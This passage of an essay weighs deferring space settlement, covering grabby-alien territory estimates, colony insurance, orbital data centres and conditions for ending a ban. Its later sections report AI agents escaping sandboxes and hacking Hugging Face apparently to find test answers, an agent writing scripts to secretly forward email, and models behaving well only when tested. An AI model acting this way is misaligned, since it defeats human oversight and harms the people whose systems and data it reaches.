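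With that many steps, humans look early. About 95% of stars will last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer, and under the power law advanced life is much more likely to appear on their planets. With six steps, humans are among the earliest 11% of advanced life even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, and among the earliest 1% if some stay habitable for more than a trillion years.

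Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by arguing that expanding civilizations set a deadline. Once they fill a region, no new civilization can arise there and find an empty sky. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must have appeared before the universe filled up, so it isn't surprising that we did.

### Fitting the model

The model has three parameters:

- **The power n**, which sets how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time. It comes from the estimate of hard steps.
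- **The birth rate** of expanding civilizations. Hanson and colleagues assume that humans have some chance of starting one soon, and that our date is typical of the dates when they start.
- **The speed of expansion.** On average, a third to a half of the universe is already occupied when a new expanding civilization starts. If the others moved slowly, we would see huge altered regions in the sky. If they move at close to light speed, almost anywhere that could see them is somewhere they have already reached. Since we see nothing, they probably travel at more than half the speed of light.

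"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilizations now control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is about 0.2% of the 17.5 billion that Ord counts as reachable, so on these estimates other civilizations would take nearly all the reachable galaxies no matter when people launched.

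Expanding alien civilizations probably wouldn't take the Milky Way. Under the same model, we should expect even one other civilization in our galaxy's past only if more than 10,000 civilizations stay quiet for each one that expands. Anyone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of expanding should doubt that the ratio is that high. The territory at risk from deferral is therefore far beyond the nearest stars.

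### How far a delay moves the border

Suppose two civilizations spread towards each other at speed s and stop where they meet. If one starts T years late, the other has closed the gap by a further sT. They split what remains equally, so the late starter's border is sT/2 closer to home. If neighbours surround it at a distance R, the share of its territory that it loses is about

3 × (sT/2) / R

Take a border 500 million light-years away and a speed close to that of light. A 1,000-year delay moves the border by 500 light-years and costs about 3 parts in a million. That is some 17 times the fraction that cosmic expansion takes in the same period, but still very small. (The formula is exact only on the straight line between the two home worlds. Elsewhere the border moves somewhat further, so the true loss is a little larger.)

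At Ord's density, a sphere of that size holds about 490,000 galaxies, so a 1,000-year delay means losing one or two of them. A civilization with no neighbours would lose about 3,200 over the same period, because it could otherwise have reached the far edge. Neighbours therefore increase the share lost but greatly reduce the number of galaxies lost. The two losses can't be added together, since a civilization hemmed in at 500 million light-years would never have reached the edge.

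The speed drops out of the formula if we use the time until the two civilizations would meet, t, instead of the distance. R is roughly s × t, so the share lost is 3T / 2t:

| Time until meeting a neighbour, if people left now | Share lost by waiting 1,000 years | Compared with cosmic expansion | Wait that a 1% gain would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 billion years | 0.7 parts in a million | 4 times | 15 million years |
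| 500 million years | 3 parts in a million | 17 times | 3.3 million years |
| 190 million years | 8 parts in a million | 44 times | 1.3 million years |
| 19 million years | 79 parts in a million | 440 times | 130,000 years |
| 6 million years | 250 parts in a million | 1,400 times | 40,000 years |

These times come from two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues tabulate. With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, a quarter of civilizations meet a neighbour within about 490 million years, and three-quarters within 2.2 billion years. With 12 steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, a quarter meet one within 190 million years. The last two rows show the nearest 1% of cases in each scenario.

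Those last rows overstate the danger. One close neighbour threatens only one side of our territory. The percentiles also include civilizations that can already see their neighbours, which we can't. A neighbour ten million light-years away would be invisible to us only if it had started expanding within the last ten million years, a tiny part of the universe's 13.8 billion. Hanson and colleagues also expect their model to be less accurate at distances under about 100 million light-years, where galaxies cluster. Even in the worst row, deferring settlement for 100 years would lose about one part in 40,000 of the territory, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the expected value of settlement by more than that.

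### Reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers haven't settled how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and the earliness argument depends on the answer. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist, which favors theories that make you typical. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all possible observers, which favors theories with more observers like you.

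*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) applies the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with many civilizations. The fact that we see no aliens rules out worlds with too many. This leaves a narrow range in which we are almost certain to meet others if we leave the galaxy. In Finnveden's simulations, probes from Earth find on average only 5% of the reachable universe still empty when they arrive, and aliens would later have taken 64% of that space if people had stayed home. He also considers a rule under which people should choose as if all their copies across the universe were making the same choice. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, this rule has the same practical implications, even if they don't believe that aliens are likely.

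Tristan Cook then compared several approaches in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Under the self-indication assumption, he put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe below 0.1%. Under the self-sampling assumption, applied to civilizations like ours, he put it between 64% and 92%, depending on his initial assumption about how common life is. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption, so Cook failed to reproduce their main result.

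Cook sees a simpler explanation for why we seem early, which is that planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life. In that case most civilizations appear at about our time, and no deadline is needed to explain our timing. He also objects that Hanson and colleagues compare Earth only with similar planets when they count hard steps, but with all advanced life when they judge earliness. Hanson answered this objection in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. If astronomers established that planets around red dwarfs, the longest-lived stars, can support advanced life, Cook's self-sampling result would swing towards expanding aliens.

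A letter in *Inference* disputes the clue itself. It argues that human evolution involved so many accidents that we are the only member of the group "advanced life", so we can't be early within it. This seems too strong, because the model needs only species that can expand through space, whatever their bodies are like. But we know of no second such species, so there may be none, as the letter claims.

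### Why there might be no race

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no sign of aliens. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply a best guess for each factor, such as how often life begins, which hides how uncertain the factors are. Suppose life is equally likely to start on one planet in ten or one in 10^30. The average is one in 20, which suggests a crowded galaxy, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone. Even with optimistic estimates from the literature, they find a large chance of little or no alien life. Their paper draws no special conclusion from our own existence, which is the main reason Finnveden's answer is so different.

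Recent papers suggest that civilizations might exist without racing for territory. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) considers mundane explanations for why we have not detected aliens, such as limits on technology that would make them hard to detect and give them less reason to explore. People would presumably face the same limits, in which case delaying settlement would not lose territory to aliens, but there would also be much less settlement to delay.

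*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* questions the assumption that expansion is easy to see. If it is quiet, we can infer little from the empty sky about how fast aliens travel. Hanson and colleagues allow that expansion may be quiet, and suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular borders in the sky. Slower expansion would mean fewer galaxies for each civilization, but each year of waiting would lose about the same share of them, since speed drops out of the formula.

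A reader's comment on Hanson's post *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* raises the possibility that a very early civilization prevents others from expanding across a huge region. If so, we would lose nothing by delaying, and a launch might be dangerous.

A short deferral loses little, whichever side of these disagreements is right. Waiting 1,000 years loses about 0.2 parts per million if humanity is alone, and a few parts per million if the model is right.

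### If aliens would use the space well

Losing galaxies to aliens is bad only if people would have done more good with them. Finnveden expresses the value of claiming a region as

v − q × a

where v is its value under human control, a is its value under alien control, and q is the chance that aliens would otherwise take it. For galaxies at the border, q is 1, because the neighbour takes whatever a late starter doesn't reach. If both would use the space equally well, the delay costs nothing. If aliens would do half as much good, it costs half as much. If they would do as much harm as people would do good, the cost doubles, to about 6 parts in a million for a 1,000-year wait. People who expect settlement to cause more suffering than happiness should welcome the loss if they think aliens would cause less.

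We have some reason to favour our own species, since other humans are more likely to share our values, although different civilizations might converge on similar goals. Cook notes that an expanding civilization could be a badly aligned AI that destroyed its makers. Supporters of deferral fear that a hasty human launch might spread such an AI, so they can't assume that human expansion would be better than alien expansion.

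Haste gives too small an advantage for reckless civilizations to spread the furthest because of it. If two expanding civilizations would meet in 500 million years, one that waited 1,000 years to get its AI right would still end up with 99.9997% of the territory it could have had.

The case for waiting would be stronger if aliens would use space well. A successful deferral gives up a few galaxies to use the rest better. Finnveden points out that using space better is worth the same whatever aliens do, because the improvement applies to every galaxy people hold. Having more galaxies is worth less if aliens would otherwise have used them well.

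### Meeting aliens after a late start

A late start could also leave humanity slightly weaker when it meets an alien civilization. In Cook's toy model of war, a civilization's chance of winning is proportional to its territory and the winner takes everything, so losing 3 parts in a million of the territory cuts the chance of winning by the same proportion. A 1,000-year gap in technology shouldn't matter, because Cook expects civilizations to be technologically mature by the time they meet, hundreds of millions of years from now.

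A permanent ban would be very different from a delay. If people never left the Solar System, a neighbouring alien civilization would reach them in roughly twice the time it would take the two to meet halfway. By then it would have perhaps 100,000 galaxies or more, and people would depend entirely on its goodwill. This is a serious objection to Deudney's proposal that people give up space settlement altogether, though the danger is extremely remote.

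An expanding alien civilization might also appear during the deferral. In the scenario that best fits Cook's model, the chance that light from one first reaches us in the next century is about one in 20 million. He thinks the greater risk comes from civilizations that are already visible but unrecognised. Early settlement wouldn't help much in that case, because after a century our probes would be at most 100 light-years away, while the aliens might have crossed the space between galaxies.

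Contact need not lead to war. Ćirković's point that defenders could destroy whatever an attacker wanted applies here too, and Finnveden imagines trade, such as paying a neighbour that experiments on conscious minds to use anaesthetic. Waiting might improve the odds of peace. Cook thinks his results matter most for the design of artificial general intelligence, because its values and commitments could last until contact, and careful design might make conflict with aliens less likely. Probes launched before that design work was done might still have the wrong commitments when they met aliens.

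## What waiting costs people on Earth

Nobody alive today will see the galaxies that humanity would lose to cosmic expansion and alien neighbours by waiting. Waiting could harm people on Earth sooner if a settlement elsewhere would have saved humanity from a disaster, or if the rule held back industries that would have made them richer.

### Garrett's case for hurrying

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024), a radio astronomer, suggests that AI usually destroys civilizations before they can live on more than one planet. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or centuries. Everyone would therefore still live on one planet when the danger came. AI weapons might escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligence might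 kill its makers with an engineered virus. People on several planets would be safer, because survivors on one could learn from a failure on another. Garrett wants governments to regulate AI and people to settle other planets sooner, though his conclusion is mostly about regulation.

His evidence is that astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. The Drake equation estimates how many are sending out radio signals in our galaxy at any time. Garrett puts the number of suitable planets that form each year at about 0.1 and takes an optimistic 0.1 for the chance that such a planet produces a technical civilization. If a civilization lasts L years, the number is

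N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilizations, which is few enough to explain the silence.

This is weak evidence about AI. Garrett says biologists put the second factor many orders of magnitude lower. If it were one in a billion, there would be only 0.0001 civilizations at a time on average, even if each lasted a million years, and the sky would be silent whatever AI did. He also writes that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. If AIs often outlived their makers, astronomers might have seen some by now. The silence fits an AI-triggered war that destroys everything better than it fits an AI that takes over.

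If superintelligence is 30 years away and an independent colony is 100 years away, as in Garrett's timetable, people would have to build the colony more than three times faster than expected to have it first. He expects AI to be a key tool for doing that, so hurrying might also bring the danger closer.

### How long a colony would need Earth

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) gives a more general version of the insurance argument. Gottlieb reasons that a catastrophe ends civilization only if it reaches every "pocket" of humanity, so people are safer if some pockets can survive when others fail.

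A colony that relies on shipments from Earth wouldn't be insurance against a catastrophe on Earth, because it would die soon after the shipments stopped. Gottlieb cites an estimate that building a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least 100 years. A self-sufficient colony would also need to make its own medicines and computer chips, which would probably take longer. Robots run by advanced AI could shorten the wait, but then the AI would exist before the colony could survive without Earth.

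How much people on Earth would lose from a deferral depends on when a colony would otherwise have become independent. If a 20-year ban delayed independence from 2130 to 2150, people would go without the protection of an independent colony in the 2130s and 2140s, so the loss would depend on the risks in those decades. A ban on off-Earth factories that build more factories could cause a long delay, since a colony needs that kind of industry to become independent, while a ban on interstellar launches alone wouldn't cause any.

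### Which disasters a colony would survive

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave rough odds that various disasters would kill everyone or permanently wreck civilization within a century. The table uses these odds to estimate how much risk 20 years without an independent Mars colony would add. The third column is a guess at how often such a colony would survive and recover.

| Disaster | Ord's odds per century | Colony survives | Added risk from a 20-year delay |
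|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.00002% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.02% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 50% | 0.33% |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 5% | 0.1% |

The total is about 0.45%, more than a million times the share of reachable galaxies that cosmic expansion puts out of reach in 20 years. If a deferral did delay an independent colony, it would have to improve the future by roughly half a percent to be worth it, a much larger improvement than the galaxy calculation requires. The 0.45% figure assumes that the risks of the 2130s will resemble Ord's estimates for this century.

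**Asteroids.** A colony would offer nearly complete protection against asteroid impacts, the smallest risk on the list. Even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would probably still be easier to live on than Mars, because it would have air, water and normal gravity. Gottlieb adds that bases around the Solar System could help people deflect asteroids, because a mission from the nearest base could reach its target sooner. Deudney worries that the same technology could steer asteroids towards Earth. Gottlieb accepts that the danger of deliberate strikes may rise, but thinks the total danger from asteroids could still fall.

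Smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war couldn't reach Mars, but such a war would probably leave survivors on Earth too, particularly in the southern hemisphere. A colony that belonged to one of the warring countries could also become a target.

Protection from pandemics is the best argument for a Mars colony. A voyage of several months works as a quarantine, and the colony could turn away ships as soon as it heard of an outbreak. This protection would fail if the disease spread undetected before the last ship left, or if somebody deliberately sent it to Mars.

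**Misaligned AI.** Gottlieb notes that Ord expects an unaligned AI that overran Earth to reach every colony too. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get to Mars, and a colony that needs computers to keep its air breathable would be easy to attack. Garrett also points out that machines travel well. A colony would therefore do little about the risk that worries Garrett most, though distance would help in more limited failures, such as a war started by AI-controlled weapons that then stopped working.

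### Shelters on Earth

Shelters on remote islands, in Antarctica or underground could give people much of the protection that space settlements would. In 1918, American Samoa kept influenza out with a strict quarantine, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

Shelters on Earth are far cheaper to supply than a colony on the Moon. Dried food for 1,000 people weighs about 220 tonnes a year. Landing that much on the Moon would take about 1,450 tonnes in Earth orbit, using the earlier estimate of 6.6 tonnes for each tonne landed. Launching it would cost $2.2 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, and still $145 million at $100 a kilogram. Governments could also build shelters within a few years, which would provide protection during the century or so before any colony could be independent.

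One advantage of a colony is that people already live there when disaster strikes. A shelter against a slow-spreading disease needs permanently isolated residents, and governments may stop paying for that after a few quiet decades. Gottlieb also reports Ord's point that space settlement inspires people, so its money wouldn't all come from the budget for preventing disasters. Still, shelters look like the better protection for this century, and no version of the deferral would forbid them.

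### Data centres in orbit

The nearest large industry that a broad deferral might affect is AI computing in orbit. In the right orbit, a solar panel is in nearly constant sunlight and collects three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, including $25.6 billion for the chips and other computing hardware:

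| Where the data centre is | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, on the electricity grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, with its own solar panels and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, with launch at $250 a kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, with launch at $100 a kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, with launch at $50 a kilogram | $30.3 billion |

BCG (2026), a consultancy, estimates that putting a gigawatt of computing into orbit at today's launch price of about $1,500 a kilogram would cost roughly $30 billion, more than the chips would cost. Orbit becomes competitive at around $100 a kilogram, a price Forethought thinks Starship could reach if each rocket flew about ten times.

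The estimated cost of computing in orbit includes a large allowance for breakdowns, because nobody can replace a failed chip there. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing power fails each year, which leaves about 62% (0.91^5) working after five years. Forethought was less concerned about cooling. It estimates that radiators would make up only 2% to 5% of the total cost, although nobody has flown radiators that good at this scale.

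Assuming AI doesn't transform the economy first, Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, 1,095 Starship launches during 2031 carry about 4 gigawatts of data centres into orbit. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are operating by the end of 2030. The FAA's site approvals currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt.

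SpaceX is planning for something much bigger. In November 2026 the FCC approved its Starmind project, with up to a million data-centre satellites. According to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, the approval covers only certain radio links, and SpaceX has to have one satellite working by 2033 and all of them by 2040. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most, partly because Starship has reached orbit only twice. (He used to work at Viasat, which petitioned against the licence.)

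A ban on interstellar launches would not affect any of this, and neither would a ban on claiming asteroids, because these satellites would be built on Earth. A cap on launches or on objects in orbit would stop the industry, and the fast scenario gives a rough estimate of the loss. With launch at $50 a kilogram, the satellites would save $6.5 billion per gigawatt over five years compared with the cheapest option on the ground. For 100 gigawatts, that comes to $130 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world output.

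The loss would be larger if companies couldn't build enough data centres on the ground, because people would go without some of the computing instead of paying a little more for it. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, reports that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres in November.

Orbital data centres could also accidentally trigger a deferral. By Forethought's figures, 100 gigawatts in orbit would require spending about $700 billion a year, or 0.6% of world output. Together with today's satellite services, that would exceed MacAskill and Moorhouse's 1% threshold for limits on space resources.

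SpaceX told the FCC (2026) that the satellites are a "first step" towards a civilization that uses the Sun's full power. But 100 gigawatts is less than a million-billionth of the Sun's output, so a quantity limit like the one suggested for mining would easily allow the data centres.

A separate reason to restrict data centres in orbit is that inspectors couldn't easily visit the chips there. A deferral that depends on an AI agreement, as in *AI 2040*, needs those inspections. Forethought also warns that companies might exploit uncertainty about which country's rules apply in orbit.

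Limits on mining would cost little at first. Gottlieb mentions Davida, an asteroid 326 km wide that is listed in one database at more than $100 trillion. That figure is misleading, because selling so much metal would make the price collapse. He also cites a study that found mining with small spacecraft would need 100 craft working for over five years to break even.

### "Until we solve the problems on Earth"

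Some people object to waiting itself, whatever its effects. Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, notes that most critics of human space settlement say they only want to delay it, and he asks "When exactly, though?" If the answer is that people should solve the problems on Earth first, he replies that "there will always be some problems on Earth", which means settlement would never begin.

He compares deferring space settlement to delaying action on climate change. In both cases, people assume their descendants will be richer and able to do the job more cheaply. But climate damage threatens the wealth that was supposed to pay for later action, and a catastrophe could likewise leave people unable to settle space. He regards leaving the work to later generations as cowardice.

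The comparison with climate change holds only insofar as settlement lowers the risk of extinction, as Ćirković accepts. It works fairly well for a Mars colony but badly for self-replicating probes, because nobody can undo their launch, whereas with climate change the harm that is hard to undo comes from waiting.

Deferring settlement until AI is aligned and the main powers can coordinate also differs from waiting until Earth has no problems. These conditions concern the dangers of the launch itself, and people could conceivably meet them. Ćirković could fairly answer that "aligned" is almost as vague as "solved" if nobody can test for it, since a government could go on saying "not yet" for centuries. His objection therefore applies to a badly written deferral, but not to deferral itself.

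He also accuses critics of judging distant descendants by today's standards, and imagines someone advising early humans in East Africa never to leave because the journey would be dangerous. But those migrants could not have launched anything that would keep copying itself across a galaxy. His criticism would also be fair against a permanent ban, but a temporary rule leaves later generations a decision that an early launch would make for them.

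Gottlieb weighs the benefits and dangers more evenly. He asks how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, and how much of each the future is likely to contain. Someone who would accept 100 people in agony only alongside 10,000 in bliss is using a ratio of 100 to 1. If they expect the future to contain only ten times as much happiness as suffering, they should try to improve it before making it longer or larger. Gottlieb is fairly optimistic that technology will increase the future's ratio of happiness to suffering. For example, colonists couldn't easily raise cattle, so they would have a strong reason to develop meat grown without animals.

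Against this he sets Deudney's six dangers of expanding into space:

- more violent wars
- asteroids used as weapons
- weaker controls on dangerous technology
- totalitarian rule
- descendants who become alien to one another
- threats that nobody has foreseen

Gottlieb thinks several of these dangers will arise whether or not people leave Earth. Colonists would have no reason to drop controls on superintelligence, because they would know that distance doesn't protect them from it. Somebody will probably build it before or during settlement anyway, which would also weaken the case for colonies as insurance. He takes the danger of war more seriously. He cites an estimate, based on the history of empires, that a government can't hold together if its messages take more than about three months to arrive or its army more than about six. Mars is within that range, but Proxima Centauri is far outside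 it.

Gottlieb leans toward colonizing space but isn't especially confident. He says the argument doesn't require starting now, since waiting might bring more wisdom and cheaper rockets. If humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, however, he sees more reason to invest early in settlement technology. A deferral that forbids only launches would allow that investment.

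## How a deferral would end

Supporters of deferral mostly want it to last until AI is aligned and the main powers can coordinate. Officials couldn't use that as a test, because one government could declare the goal met while another denied it, and neither would be clearly wrong. Rival governments need an exit condition that they can each check and reach the same answer about.

### What a test could require

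Testing could hardly show that an AI is safe enough for large-scale settlement, though it could show that one is unsafe. If a flaw appears with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when p is 3/n. After n clean trials, testers could therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. They would need 30,000 clean trials to show that p is below 1 in 10,000, the limit used in planetary protection. If physics allows a galactic catastrophe, ten billion settlements would have a 90% chance of avoiding one if p were 1 in 100 billion, and showing that p is below that level would take 300 billion clean trials. Each trial would also have to resemble centuries of running a settlement, and an AI that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

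It makes sense to lift the ban in steps. A few probes that physically can't copy themselves more than a fixed number of times could leave once their AI met a standard near 1 in 10,000. Probes that can copy themselves without limit would have to wait for stronger evidence, such as a mathematical proof of what their AI can't do, which nobody can yet produce for a large neural network. Governments could also require a period, perhaps five years, in which inspectors with full access found no advanced AI on Earth escaping its developer's control.

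The quantity to measure for the agreement between the main powers is d, the chance of catching a cheater in time. Each side could plant mock violations, such as undeclared AI chips or a mislabelled payload, and see whether the inspectors found them. If they found 29 out of 29, the powers could be 95% confident that d was above 90%, the level needed in the version of the launch game where a head start is worth 100. The test would somewhat overstate d, because a government that was really cheating would try harder to hide it.

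Rules for space are easier to check, since a treaty is either in force or not. At a minimum, every state able to launch a probe would have ratified rules on who may settle where, who is responsible for a probe after its makers have died, and how settlers may treat the minds they create. Ratification would not show that the rules are good. Peppiatt would insist on proven safeguards against suffering, and Stone on a government that can police a galaxy, a much harder condition to meet.

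A scientific panel like COSPAR's, but independent of launch agencies and AI companies, could run the technical tests. Governments would have to make the final decision, because science can't settle how much risk is acceptable. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligent AI will help people work out rules for space. That is reasonable once evidence other than the AI's own advice shows that it is aligned.

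### Where things stood in autumn 2026

The nearest thing to a common alignment standard in the United States was the accord that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. In the text quoted by Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements. The signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

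In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But they didn't adopt a single method of testing or a common auditor appointed by the government, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The agreement is some progress on alignment, but each company could pass a different audit by a firm it had chosen itself, so a panel deciding whether to lift a deferral couldn't compare the results.

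The United States and China have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared practice might eventually lead to shared tests, but it is still far from letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

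Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also reports that Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips three days earlier, and that Beijing had objected. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved what the software proposed.

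The US-China relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A deferral would have to outlast both leaders' time in office, so a sensible exit test would require the agreement to have survived at least one change of leader in each country.

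The evidence on alignment became more worrying during 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for the answers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and ended on 13 July, and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. In September, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations.

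On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a safety measure, training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. A panel would probably want developers to be able to explain such failures before trusting the same methods on a probe.

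These incidents don't show that every AI would misbehave on a probe. OpenAI said that the main model in the July attack was an internal one running with reduced safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman responded to the lawsuit by saying every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. Companies that look harder will find more incidents. But the agents broke rules while pursuing a task that people had given them, and that behavior would be dangerous in a probe told to build a factory. People stopped the September run after two hours, but nobody on Earth could step in so quickly if a distant probe did the same.

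Nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times and had made 27 cases public. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. The September episode might not count under that definition, because reviewers did stop it. A rule requiring five years without a failure would be worthless if companies could choose the definition.

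Outside scrutiny of AI developers is improving slowly. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI has begun a pilot giving four organisations access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage their developers' work. It can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Anyone judging whether the condition for ending a deferral had been met would need the same access without those limits, and at Chinese companies too.

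### Expiry dates and renewal

If nobody can yet write a precise test for ending a deferral, it could expire on a set date unless governments renew it. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Jefferson got the figure from mortality tables, which implied that half of all living adults would be dead in a little under 19 years. Madison replied that repeatedly expiring laws would leave property and contracts insecure. A settlement ban that expired would have a similar drawback, because each approaching expiry would encourage countries to get their rockets ready.

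Intelsat's founders avoided this problem by keeping their interim agreements of 1964 in force until permanent ones replaced them in 1973. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreements capped every member at 40%. The United States accepted the cap to keep the other members in the network, whereas the country with the best rockets might gain most if talks on space settlement failed.

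What happens when governments disagree may matter more than the date itself. Suppose five powers review a ban every 20 years, and each is independently 80% likely to vote for any motion. A motion that needs all five then passes about 33% of the time. The table compares a ban that ends unless all five renew it with one that continues unless all five lift it:

| Years after signing | Still in force if renewal needs all five | Still in force if lifting needs all five |
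|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 67% |
| 40 | 11% | 45% |
| 60 | 4% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 14% |

The numbers are invented, but under either default a single government can get its way by refusing to vote with the others.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have both discussed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from extinction and then works out what it should do with its future. In *The Precipice*, Ord places it between reaching safety and pursuing humanity's full potential. According to a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, it might take tens of thousands of years. If a deferral lasted until the reflection was complete, no probes would launch until people had answered moral questions as well as technical ones.

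Waiting 10,000 years would put only about 32,000 of the 17.5 billion reachable galaxies out of reach, but keeping the world stable for that long would be hard. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe per century adds up to about 10% over 10,000 years. To have even odds of lasting that long, an agreement would need a chance of collapse below 0.007% a year, about 900 times lower than the rate implied by the *AI 2040* estimate for a US–China deal.

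Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 post. He argued that a world government strong enough to prevent major change everywhere would be dangerous, and he worried that the period might never end. Another difficulty is that people might go on disagreeing, so nobody could tell when they had reflected enough. Ord's partial answer is that people only need to be confident enough about the broad direction before each irreversible step, even if they haven't finished moral philosophy. That would fit lifting the ban in stages.

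AI could do centuries' worth of thinking in a few years, which would remove most of the problem of keeping the world stable in the meantime. But whoever trained the AI would influence its conclusions, and if one country's system did the thinking, it could lock in that country's values.

### An AI supervisor on every probe

Delaney and Taylor's nightwatchman plan, published by Forethought, could end only after people had settled the design and rules of the AI that travels with each probe, and perhaps only once technology was nearly mature.

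Waiting for mature technology could postpone settlement indefinitely. Nobody can list all future inventions, so a cautious government could always say that another dangerous technology might exist. The design would be easier to judge, but the plan demands 100% reliability in every star system. Delaney and Taylor accept that this is impossible today and hope that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible. Trials couldn't demonstrate 100% reliability, because any finite number of successful trials leaves some risk of failure.

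Legitimate authorities would be able to update the code, for example after a vote. If settlers had spread across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, collecting the votes would take tens of thousands of years, and announcing the result would take as long again. Most settlements would therefore remain under the code their probes left with for a very long time.

Besides the risks of a bad permanent code and a shared bug, Delaney and Taylor acknowledge that the surveillance would make the future worse for people who greatly value freedom and privacy. They also accept that switching the nightwatchmen off once galaxies lose contact would do nothing about suffering within a galaxy.

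### The seabed

Governments have several times banned an activity until they could agree on rules for it. In December 1969 the United Nations General Assembly declared that states and companies must not exploit the seabed beyond national waters until an international regime existed. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. The resolution wasn't legally binding, so the countries that had opposed it could choose whether to comply.

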